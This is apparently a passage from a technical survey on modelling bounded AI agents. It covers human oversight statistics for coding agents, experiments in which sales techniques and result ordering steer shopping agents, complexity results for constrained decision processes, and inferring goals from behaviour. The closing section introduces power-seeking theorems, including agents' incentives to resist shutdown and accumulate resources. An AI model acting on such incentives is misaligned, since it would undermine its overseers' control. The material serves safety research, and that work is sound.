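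Developers often let agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on this question, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than 5. In interviews, teams said they limited steps because the tasks were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs caused delays. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. The survey ended in October 2025, and the typical limit may have risen since.

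Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already work with more autonomy than people gave them.

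Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. A model with a fixed delay for every action would miss this change from approving actions in advance to monitoring them. Some of the change may instead come from users adjusting a setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default, or from people who distrust the agent leaving before they become experienced.

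Monitoring can replace approval only if the user can undo a mistake. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, and that 73% had some human involvement. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks that its customers carried out elsewhere.

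The agent also causes some of the delays. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A modeller should therefore treat asking as an action that the agent chooses and that causes a delay.

### Simulated markets

In a market, other parties control many of the frictions an agent faces, including how quickly offers arrive and how hard they are to find. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents buy meals and building work from other AI agents. Every buyer model tested favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Responding first gave a seller a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage.

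A small disadvantage to waiting could explain why buyers take the first offer, without any error on their part. If the offers are equally good, as the businesses were in a related test of search order, an idealised agent loses nothing by taking the first one. The effect of adding search results is harder to reconcile with the ideal. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the buyers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Extra options never leave an idealised agent worse off, because it can ignore them without using any time or effort.

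Stronger models do better when they can see all the options at once. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels shown side by side. Only five, all small or weak, chose the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever its price and quality. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that the order of evidence affected agents' answers more when they had to search for documents than when they received everything at the start. This suggests part of the problem is how agents search and when they stop.

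Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for this in *CAVEAT*. They tested shopping agents in simulated online shops where exactly one product was best for the user. The agents bought that product in 78.6% of runs in neutral shops, but in only 17.3% when the shops used sponsored placement, hidden costs and other common sales techniques. The products and final prices were the same in both cases. With a catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral shop and in none of 50 runs in the shop that used sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

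The agent could have turned the page, so the shop's ordering caused these failures only in combination with the agent's own stopping rule. Accepting a good option after a short search is sensible when the first results are a fair sample, but here the seller had chosen them. Li and colleagues changed the stopping rule by adding instructions and checks that made the agent settle the user's goal before browsing and verify its choice before buying. It then found the best product 80% of the time. In a smaller shop, more reasoning raised the same model's success rate from 51.7% to 90%.

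Agents can also wait too long to accept an offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which buyers and sellers post offers until they agree on a price. In theory, each round should produce six trades. Markets of GPT-5.4 agents averaged only 2.2 to 3.8, because the agents kept improving their offers by one cent instead of accepting one. They achieved between 36% and 67% of the possible gains from trade, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 91% in its best round.

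A modeller who estimated a cost of waiting from the agents that took the first offer would wrongly predict quick trades in this market. The two experiments used different models as well as different market rules, so they don't show which caused the difference. Running the same models in both markets would help identify the cause.

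## Which constraints keep the model solvable

When choosing constraints, a modeller has to check whether the resulting model is tractable, meaning that a formula or a practical algorithm can solve it. Capping average token use only adds one constraint to a linear program, but capping memory can turn the same task into a search that no computer could finish.

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited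 time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. These labels describe worst cases, so a particular instance of a hard problem may still be easy.

### Constraints that keep the model easy

An idealised agent's problem is easy to solve if the agent can observe the state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the linear program for the optimal policy has 400 variables, one for each pair of state and action. Researchers already had polynomial-time methods for such problems when Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that splitting the work among a very large number of processors would probably not speed it up much.

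However, "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. If a coding agent works on 30 files and the state records which ones it has edited, there are 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) notes that decision processes can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones still need better practical algorithms.

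Several constraints barely make the model harder to solve. Each cap on average resource use adds one inequality to the linear program. A constant hazard rate only changes the discount factor. If the agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, and failure ends the task, the modeller multiplies the discount factor by 0.99. With softmax choice and a fixed default, the modeller can still use the usual method, which is to guess the values and then repeatedly apply the softened Bellman equation to every state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each pass cuts the largest remaining error by at least 10%, so 44 passes cut it at least 100-fold.

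In one special class of problems, a price on information makes the model easier than the ideal one. Emanuel Todorov introduced this class in *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* and developed it in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009). The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, pays λ per nat for departing from the default probabilities p0, and does not discount. If we write z(s) = exp(V(s)/λ), the Bellman equation becomes

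z(s) = exp(R(s)/λ) · Σ p0(s′ | s) · z(s′)

The equation no longer contains a maximum and only multiplies each unknown z by known numbers, so the model is a set of linear equations, one for each state. In the earlier choice between two files, with λ = 5, the first file's possible patches, worth 10, 5 and 0, have z-values of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The file's z is their average, 3.70. The second file contains one patch worth 7, so its z is 4.06. The agent opens each file with probability proportional to its z, which gives 52% for the second file, as before.

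Todorov used this method to find shortest paths through a network of 190,914 internet routers, and it was about five times faster than dynamic programming. But the equations are no longer linear if the agent discounts later rewards. A more serious restriction is that the agent must control the probability of every random outcome. A coding agent can decide whether to run an unreliable test, but not whether the test passes. In Todorov's class, it could make a pass more likely by incurring the information cost.

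The model can still be solved when the agent influences only part of the state, but the linear method no longer works. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost* (Bušić and Meyn, 2018) gives the example of a car climbing a hill in wind and rain, where the linear solution would require the driver to change the weather. Bušić and Meyn separate the part of the state that the agent influences from the part that it doesn't, and replace the linear method with a differential equation. They start with an agent that always follows its default and gradually increase the weight on utility, which gives the optimal policy for every weight along the way. For a problem with more than 1,000 states, this took less than an hour on a laptop.

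### When the agent cannot see or remember everything

Now suppose the agent sees one of 10 possible observations at each step instead of the state, and its memory has 5 states. A deterministic controller specifies an action and a next memory state for each of the 50 combinations of memory state and observation. With 4 actions, there are 20 possibilities for each combination, so there are 20⁵⁰ controllers, or about 10⁶⁵.

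The problem is hard because a controller with limited memory has to use the same rule in many situations, not because of the size of this number. A change to the rule that helps in one situation may do harm in another. The fully observed task with 100 states has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, but the linear program finds the best one without listing them, because an agent that can tell all the states apart can improve its action in one state without changing what it does in the others.

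For example, suppose a coding agent has to name the same database column in two files, and has forgotten its first choice by the time it reaches the second file. Using name A in both files is worth 10, using name B in both is worth 8, and a mismatch is worth 0. If the agent picks name A with probability p each time, its expected utility is

10p² + 8(1 − p)²

The agent earns 10 on average at p = 1 and 8 at p = 0, but only 4.5 at p = 0.5. A method that starts at p = 0.4 and makes small improvements will end at p = 0 and miss the better policy. An agent that remembered its first choice could pick a name at random and then repeat it, earning 9 on average, so there would be no dip between the two policies. A maximisation problem is convex if mixing any two permitted solutions gives another permitted solution that is at least as good as the corresponding average. Small improvements can't get stuck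 at an inferior solution in a convex problem.

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for an agent that observes and remembers nothing and only chooses fixed probabilities for its actions. They take the known NP-hard problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a network with no two linked, and turn it into a task in which each action names a node. The agent receives a penalty if it names the same node twice in a row, or a node linked to the previous one. The policy with the lowest penalty spreads the agent's choices evenly over the largest unlinked set, so anyone who could calculate that penalty would also know the size of the set.

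Vlassis and colleagues also cite a proof that finding the best deterministic controller of limited size is NP-hard even if the agent observes the state, so a size limit alone can make an otherwise easy problem hard.

Partial observation is hard to solve even when the agent has unlimited memory, because the best action may then depend on everything the agent has seen. With 10 possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the optimal policy under partial observation is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that an agent probably could not carry out this policy efficiently, even if its designer had unlimited time to prepare. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, requiring the policy to be small puts the problem in a lower complexity class, but it is still NP-hard.

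*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that if the task has no fixed length, it is undecidable whether any policy achieves a given expected reward, with or without discounting. Even small tasks can be undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) considers processes with four actions and seven states, where the agent cannot observe the state at all. It shows that no algorithm can determine, for every such process, whether some sequence of actions ends in a given state with a probability above one in seven.

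### Prices and hard limits

A modeller can limit an agent's thinking with a penalty for each minute or a cap on total minutes, and the model is usually easier to solve with the penalty. Suppose a coding agent has three candidate repairs. Submitting a correct one is worth 1, submitting a wrong one is worth −1, and submitting nothing is worth 0. The first repair has a 30% chance of being correct and takes 6 minutes to test. Each of the other two has a 20% chance and takes 5 minutes. All three are more likely to be wrong than right, so the agent submits a repair only if it has passed its test.

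Suppose an agent can test three possible repairs, and finding a correct one is worth 1. The first test takes 6 minutes and has a 30% chance of success, while the other two take 5 minutes each and have a 20% chance. If each minute of testing reduces the agent's payoff by 0.045, the agent can judge each test separately. Only the first is worth running, because its expected gain of 0.3 exceeds the 0.27 deducted for time, whereas each of the others would gain 0.2 and lose 0.225. If the agent instead has a cap of 10 minutes, the tests compete for the same time. The first has the best chance per minute, but it leaves only 4 minutes, too few for another test. Running the other two is better because it finds a correct repair 36% of the time, compared with 30% for the first. With many repairs, choosing which tests to run becomes a packing problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning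 Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that this problem is NP-hard even if each option has at most one test.

They also prove that dividing a fixed amount of thinking time among several problems is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check). The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if each extra hour on a problem always helps less than the hour before, because the agent can then give each hour to the problem where it helps most. That rule fails if an algorithm needs time to get started. In one of their examples, a newspaper company uses computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With 5 hours, it saves the most (2.5) by dividing the time between two of the cities, but with 6 hours, it saves the most (4) by spending them all on the third.

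Prices and average budgets also combine well. If the agent observes the state and has a fixed default policy, the problem stays convex under an information cost when it is written in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Average budgets are linear in these frequencies, so adding any number of them keeps the problem convex. In rational inattention, where the agent also chooses its default policy, a single decision is still a convex problem. But in a long task, the agent's actions affect what it will later be uncertain about, and convexity is no longer guaranteed.

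Hard limits quickly enlarge the model. Three hard budgets with 100 levels each multiply the number of states by a million, while three budgets that only have to hold on average add three constraints to a linear program.

### Splitting the problem and approximating it

A modeller can sometimes reduce the work without losing accuracy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* shows how to split a model whose stages come one after another. The modeller solves the later stage first, once for each value of the variables that link it to the earlier stage. Suppose a task has two stages with 1,000 possible plans each, and the first stage affects the second only through the remaining budget, which has 10 levels. The modeller then evaluates 11,000 cases instead of a million pairs of plans.

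Otherwise, the modeller has to settle for an approximation. Discounting makes this possible even for some undecidable problems. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 10, the discounted rewards after the first 66 steps total less than 0.1, so an algorithm can ignore them. The calculation is then finite, though it may still take far too long. Without discounting, Madani and colleagues show that even the approximate problem is undecidable. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of partially observed problem, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to guarantee a policy within any constant factor of the best one.

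An approximation with no guarantee can still be accurate. Todorov used a decision process from the linear class to approximate an ordinary one about repairing a machine. The resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimal one, while a random policy was 64% worse. Todorov had no bound on the error in other problems.

A poor approximation can also mislead a modeller about the agent. In the column-naming example, the method that ended at p = 0 would predict that a forgetful agent uses name B and loses 2. The modeller might blame the agent's memory for this loss, when the solution method caused it. Starting the method from several values of p would reveal the mistake.

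### Why a limited agent can be harder to model

Modellers add constraints because real agents can't do the idealised agent's calculations, but working out what a constrained agent should do can take even more calculation.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents that must choose between planning further and acting on their current plan, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They construct a new decision process in which each state pairs a state of the world with a stage of the planner's computation. With 100 states of the world and a planner that takes a million steps, the new process has up to 100 million states.

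In theory, solving this process is at most polynomially harder than running the planner. This is a milder result than Conitzer and Sandholm's, partly because it assumes a single planner whose steps are all known in advance. But listing those steps may require running the planner to the end, and by then the agent has solved the original problem. Lin and colleagues therefore call the exact solution "utterly impractical" and use an approximation that looks ahead only one step of thinking.

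Fitting a constrained model to data can also be harder. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) compares people who always choose their favourite option with people who choose their favourite among the options they notice. With four options, a model of the first group only has to specify one of 24 possible rankings. A model of limited attention must also specify which options the person notices in each of 11 menus, which gives 630,118,440 combinations.

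The researchers used constraint programming, which rules out groups of combinations as soon as they conflict with the data. In an experiment on choices between knitted dresses, 82 of the 277 people made choices that no ranking of the dresses could explain. One model of limited attention perfectly fitted the choices of 75 of those 82. Analysing this experiment and a larger one took a few hours on a laptop, so a search that grows rapidly with the size of the problem can still be manageable when the problem is small.

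One reply to the paradox is that the modeller solves the model in advance, so the agent only has to act on the solution. The same reply is given to the regress of deciding how long to think. It works well for fixed-size memory, because every permitted controller is small enough for the agent to run, but less well for partial observation with unlimited memory, because the optimal policy is probably too demanding to carry out. It also doesn't help if the modeller can't solve the model either.

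Training could produce a good controller by trial and error, without anyone calculating the best one. But finding the best small controller is NP-hard, and most researchers believe that no algorithm, including training, can always do it in polynomial time. Training may find the best controller for some tasks, but for others we should expect it to stop at a worse one, as the method of small improvements did with the column names. The solution of the constrained model is therefore an upper limit on a trained agent's performance, and we can only find out how close the agent comes to it by observing its behaviour.

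The table gives the difficulty of solving each kind of model exactly:

| Constraint | Method of solution | Difficulty | Behaviour it can reproduce | Behaviour it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | Lower the discount factor | Polynomial | Decline with task length | Recovery from mistakes |
| Noisy choice or information cost, with a fixed default and full observation | Repeated passes through the softened Bellman equation, or linear equations in Todorov's class | Polynomial | Random scatter, or a lean towards the first option | Disasters caused by false beliefs |
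| Average budget | Linear program | Polynomial | A mix of cheap and careful methods | Work left unfinished at a cut-off |
| Hard budget | Bellman equation with the remaining budget in the state | Polynomial in the number of budget levels, which multiply with each extra budget | Unfinished work, and gambles near the limit | Mistakes made with budget to spare |
| Price on thinking | Bellman equation over states of knowledge, or the one-step rule as an approximation | Easy if the agent can judge each test separately, but the states of knowledge can multiply exponentially | Stopping early | Replacing a right answer with a wrong one |
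| Cap on thinking | Search over combinations of computations | NP-hard, and PSPACE-hard in some versions | Options left unexamined | Stopping early with time to spare |
| Partial observation with unlimited memory | Bellman equation over beliefs | PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, undecidable without one | Tests run to gather information | Forgetting |
| Fixed-size memory | Search over controllers, or small improvements to one | NP-hard | Forgetting, and cooperation in games of known length | Failure to use information that is in memory |

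## Telling an agent's goals from its limits

Once modellers can solve a constrained model, they can fit it to an agent's behaviour. A close fit doesn't show that the model is right, because different combinations of goals and constraints can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a coding agent chooses between the same two patches many times and picks the better one 70% of the time. Under softmax choice, the probability of picking the better patch is

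P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/λ))

where g is the gap between the values that the agent places on the two patches and λ is the noise. A gap of 5 with noise of 5.9 gives 70%, and so does a gap of 1 with noise of 1.18. In the strong-preference account, the agent cares a lot about quality but often errs. In the weak-preference account, it cares less and errs less. The ratio g/λ is identifiable, meaning that enough data could settle it, but more choices between these patches will never reveal g and λ separately.

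The difference matters when something competes with the agent's goal. If the agent gets a bonus worth 2 for submitting the worse patch, the strong-preference account predicts that it still picks the better patch 62% of the time, while the weak-preference account predicts 30%. A bonus can also help test which account is right. A bonus worth 2 for submitting the better patch raises the gap to 7 in the strong-preference account and 3 in the weak-preference account, so they predict that the agent picks the better patch 77% and 93% of the time, respectively.

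### Planners and rewards

This test assumes that the agent values the bonus at 2. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observation removes the need for some assumption of this kind. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and limits. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer R and p from it. The result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

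Suppose a coding agent always runs half the tests and then submits its patch. Several pairs of planner and reward produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the effort of testing against its benefits | High for a working program | The agent wants a working program but finds testing costly |
| Perfect | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | The agent wants to run half the tests |
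| Indifferent | 0 for everything | The agent follows a routine and wants nothing |
| Minimises reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | The agent hates running half the tests and always does what it hates |

Most people would choose the first row. The argument that neither behaviour nor simplicity justifies this choice has five steps:

1. Any reward function fits any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal.
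2. Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Applying a planner to a reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
3. The last three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few more lines of code, which makes them almost as simple as any pair can be.
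4. The sensible pair also specifies which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. People disagree about this, so it seems to require information that the policy doesn't contain. The sensible pair is therefore probably more complex.
5. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

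Measuring complexity by running time as well as program length doesn't avoid the problem. The bonus test can't rule out a reversed pair either. An agent might prefer the worse patch by 5, dislike the bonus by 2, and tend to choose whatever it values less. It would pick the better patch 70% of the time without the bonus and 77% with it, the same rates as in the strong-preference account.

### Replies to the argument

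The fourth step is the weakest. The sensible pair may be complicated, but so is the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy might be to describe the goal and limits that produce it. In that case, the sensible pair would be at least as simple as the others. An argument like the fourth step would seem to show that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws of nature, since a "law" that just lists every event fits all the data. But this objection doesn't affect the fifth step, because a reversed pair is only a few symbols longer than the sensible one, and a different programming language could cancel that difference.

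A modeller who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour doesn't have to choose between pairs of goals and limits that predict the same thing, as long as the agent stays the same. The choice matters when predicting what the agent would do with fewer limits. If tests were free and instant, an agent that wants a working program would run all of them, while one that wants to run half the tests would still run half.

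Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how many of these assumptions would be enough. In the optimistic case, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and an algorithm learns the rest from psychology papers and other writing. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, is formally very close to a matter of taste.

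Observers can sometimes also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the one hand that beats hers. An observer could tell which from her algorithm. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. If she wants to lose, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But this works only if the observer knows what the variables in the algorithm stand for. A language model's written reasoning can provide similar evidence, though it may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

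### Models that fit too much

Even a modeller who is sure of the agent's goal can choose a constraint so flexible that it explains any behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove this in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* for models that add random shocks to utility, both for single agents and for games.

Suppose an agent values patch A at 10 and patch B at 5, but submits patch B 70% of the time. Let patch A have no shock, and let patch B's shock be +6 with a probability of 70% and −14 otherwise. The shocks average zero, and the agent submits patch B whenever its shock is +6, so the model fits perfectly. With different shocks, it could fit any other percentage. Softmax choice rules out this explanation only because it requires both patches' shocks to have the same extreme value distribution.

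Haile and colleagues recommend restricting how the shocks can vary across related games and testing the resulting changes in behaviour. If the shocks in the example stay the same and patch A gets a bonus of 2, patch A's total is 12 and patch B's never exceeds 11. The agent should then never submit patch B again, so a single run in which it does would refute the model.

*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that if response times meet a simple condition, choices reveal preferences without any assumption about the distribution of the noise. The length of a language model's reasoning might serve the same purpose, although it also depends on the effort setting. Zhao likewise studied hazards within a task by using information from repeated runs that success rates alone don't contain.

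Models of limited attention are just as flexible. Akgün and Gerasimou give an example in which someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X, and X when all three are available. One explanation is that the person likes X best but overlooks it when the only other option is Z. Another is that they like X least and choose it only when they notice nothing else. Under one rule for how attention works, 11 combinations of preference and attention fit these four choices, and under another rule, 6 do.

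To account for this flexibility, Akgün and Gerasimou also measure how often each model fits random choices. We learn less from a model that fits 90% of people and 80% of random choosers than from one that fits 60% of people and 5% of random choosers.

### How wrong assumptions distort inferred goals

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates an agent's reward function from its behaviour, given an assumption about how the agent plans. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated goal can be wrong too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a person who buys a product in flashy packaging because they can't properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this infers that the person values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, such a mistake moves the robot's estimate towards the opposite of the true goal. An observer could make a similar mistake about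 the shopping agent that stopped on the first of 88 pages, by assuming that it had compared every product.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how much irrational behaviour harms reward inference with how much misunderstanding that behaviour does. In simulations, wrongly assuming softmax choice made the inferred rewards much worse, and this mattered far more than the type of irrationality. One simulated agent looked at most four steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward when a larger one was too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumed softmax choice would conclude that the agent valued the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one.

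*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard assumptions can tolerate. The assumption that the agent is optimal tolerates none, while the assumption of softmax choice tolerates a wrong noise parameter. For example, an observer who assumes noise of 1 for the strong-preference agent infers a gap of 0.85 instead of 5, but every other gap shrinks by the same factor, so the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. A correct ranking is no longer guaranteed once the observer adds a reward of known size, because a bonus of 2 for the worse patch outweighs a gap of 0.85 but not a gap of 5.

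Assuming softmax choice does not prevent errors in inferred goals that come from a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a quick fix that pays off now and a thorough fix that pays off ten steps later. If its discount factor is 0.9, it values the thorough fix, before discounting, 2.87 times as much as the quick one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers a ratio of only 1.11.

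Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor causes a large error in the inferred goal. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. A reward of 910 for entering some state and −1,000 for leaving it one step later adds up to 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so the observer thinks these rewards have no effect on behaviour and can't rule out that they are part of the agent's goal. At the true discount factor they add up to 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, twice the gap between the two patches in the strong-preference account. Larger rewards of this kind would produce larger errors.

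Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly identical behaviour can come from opposite goals. An agent that picks patch A 50.1% of the time and one that picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences under softmax choice. Their measure of error compares how goals rank policies and ignores how strong the preferences are, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find that a small error about the planner can cause a large error in the reward, but their example needs a bias that affects exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They also prove a reassuring bound:

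expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's real policy and the assumed one. Halving D halves the bound. The constant c is a lower limit on how sharply the log-probabilities of actions curve as the reward changes. The theorem requires this limit to hold everywhere, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it doesn't.

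Their experiments used simulated agents that underestimated the randomness of their environment or were short-sighted, and ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the assumed policy got closer to the real one. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

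The two sets of results are compatible because the observer in the experiments already knew the whole reward function except for one number, such as the position of the landing pad. This excludes strange possibilities such as the reward of 910 followed by −1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among them. For a coding agent, inferring how much it values speed relative to correctness is therefore much safer than inferring its whole goal from scratch.

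### Testing by changing a constraint

Experimenters have more control over a language-model agent than over a person. They can run it many times from the same starting point and change one setting at a time. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Fix and record the constraints that are observable, such as the sampling temperature, token budget and context length.
2. Simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the models to it, and check whether the fitting method recovers the model and parameters that produced the data.
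3. Change one constraint or incentive, and write down what each model predicts before running the agent.
4. Score the predictions on new runs, and compare them with those of simpler models.

*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulations in the second step to validate models of people doing simple laboratory tasks. It keeps the task model, the agent model and the statistical model of the data separate, so that a change in one doesn't hide a mistake in another. For the two patches, the simulations would show immediately that the fitting method can't distinguish the gap from the noise.

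The change in the third step has to be one for which the models predict different behaviour. If all the agent's noise comes from sampling a single token, halving the temperature halves λ, and both the strong-preference and weak-preference models predict that the agent will pick the better patch 84% of the time. The experiment would confirm that sampling causes the noise, but it wouldn't show how much the agent cares about quality.

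The bonus separates the two accounts if the agent values it. An experimenter can check this by offering two identical patches, one with the bonus, and swapping their order to cancel any preference for the first item. The agent should choose the patch with the bonus 58% of the time under the strong-preference account and 84% of the time under the weak-preference account. A result of 50% would suggest that the agent ignores the bonus. This is a real possibility for language models, which have often responded little to the size of imaginary prizes.

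Suppose the agent does pick the better patch more often when that patch carries a bonus of 2, choosing it in 39 of 50 new runs. This result is about 220 times as likely under the strong-preference account as under the weak-preference account, but only about twice as likely as under a simpler model in which the bonus has no effect and the rate stays at 70%. Fifty runs are therefore enough to reject the weak-preference account, but not to show that the bonus works. A bonus of 10 would help, because the expected rate would then be 93% under the strong-preference account and still 70% if the bonus has no effect.

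To test the agent that runs half the tests, the experimenter can use the same check as for stopping early, which is to give it a larger budget and ask for more effort. If neither changes its behaviour, another constraint might still be responsible, so the result doesn't prove that running half the tests is its goal. Axiom tests wouldn't settle the question either, because an agent can pursue that goal as consistently as any other.

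### Costs chosen after the fact

Critics of resource-rational analysis say that it fits its explanations to behaviour after the fact. If an agent stops early, the modeller says that thinking uses many resources, and if it continues for too long, that thinking uses few. Ostwald and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently unconstrained cost function can make any policy optimal, but add that constructing such a function need not explain the behaviour.

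The answer is to keep the estimated cost fixed and use it to predict behaviour on a new task. In the earlier example with patches worth 10, 5 and 0, an agent that inspects one patch, and inspects another only after seeing the 5, must have a cost per inspection between 2.5 and 3.125. If the experimenter doubles the values to 20, 10 and 0 and the cost stays the same, the best plan is to keep inspecting until it is clear which patch is worth 20. The model therefore predicts that the agent will inspect a second patch after seeing the 0, which it didn't do before.

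If the agent doesn't change its behaviour, the modeller might reply that the cost of an inspection rises with the stakes. This could be true, but it is a new hypothesis that needs its own test on another set of values. A modeller who keeps revising the cost after each failure, without predicting a new result, has only redescribed the behaviour.

Evidence other than the agent's behaviour can also support the penalty a modeller assigns to computation. Armstrong and Mindermann note that many human biases might be the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. But using this to infer people's goals would require assuming that those goals roughly match evolution's, an assumption they reject. The developer of a language model has better records of what training rewarded. If training deducted 0.001 from the reward for every token, the modeller can start from that figure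 instead of estimating one from the behaviour. The trained model may not have learned to act according to this penalty, so the modeller still has to check their predictions on new tasks.

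## Testing a conclusion: do imperfect agents still seek power?

A modeller can sometimes make a useful prediction about an agent without knowing its goals or limits, if the prediction holds for almost any goals and limits. The best-known candidate in AI safety is that capable agents will seek power. An agent can't finish its task after someone switches it off, and money and computing power help with almost any task. Agents with very different goals would therefore have the same reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. For example, Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that turned the planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture.

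*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that idealised agents in Markov decision processes tend to seek power. Later papers relaxed the assumption that the agent is optimal, and then the assumption that it could have any goal. Relaxing the second assumption affects the result much more than relaxing the first.

### The theorem for ideal agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the agent goes left, a ghost kills it and the game ends. If it goes right, it can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes can have any rewards, so death may have the highest reward.

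Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of what an optimal agent could earn from then on:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

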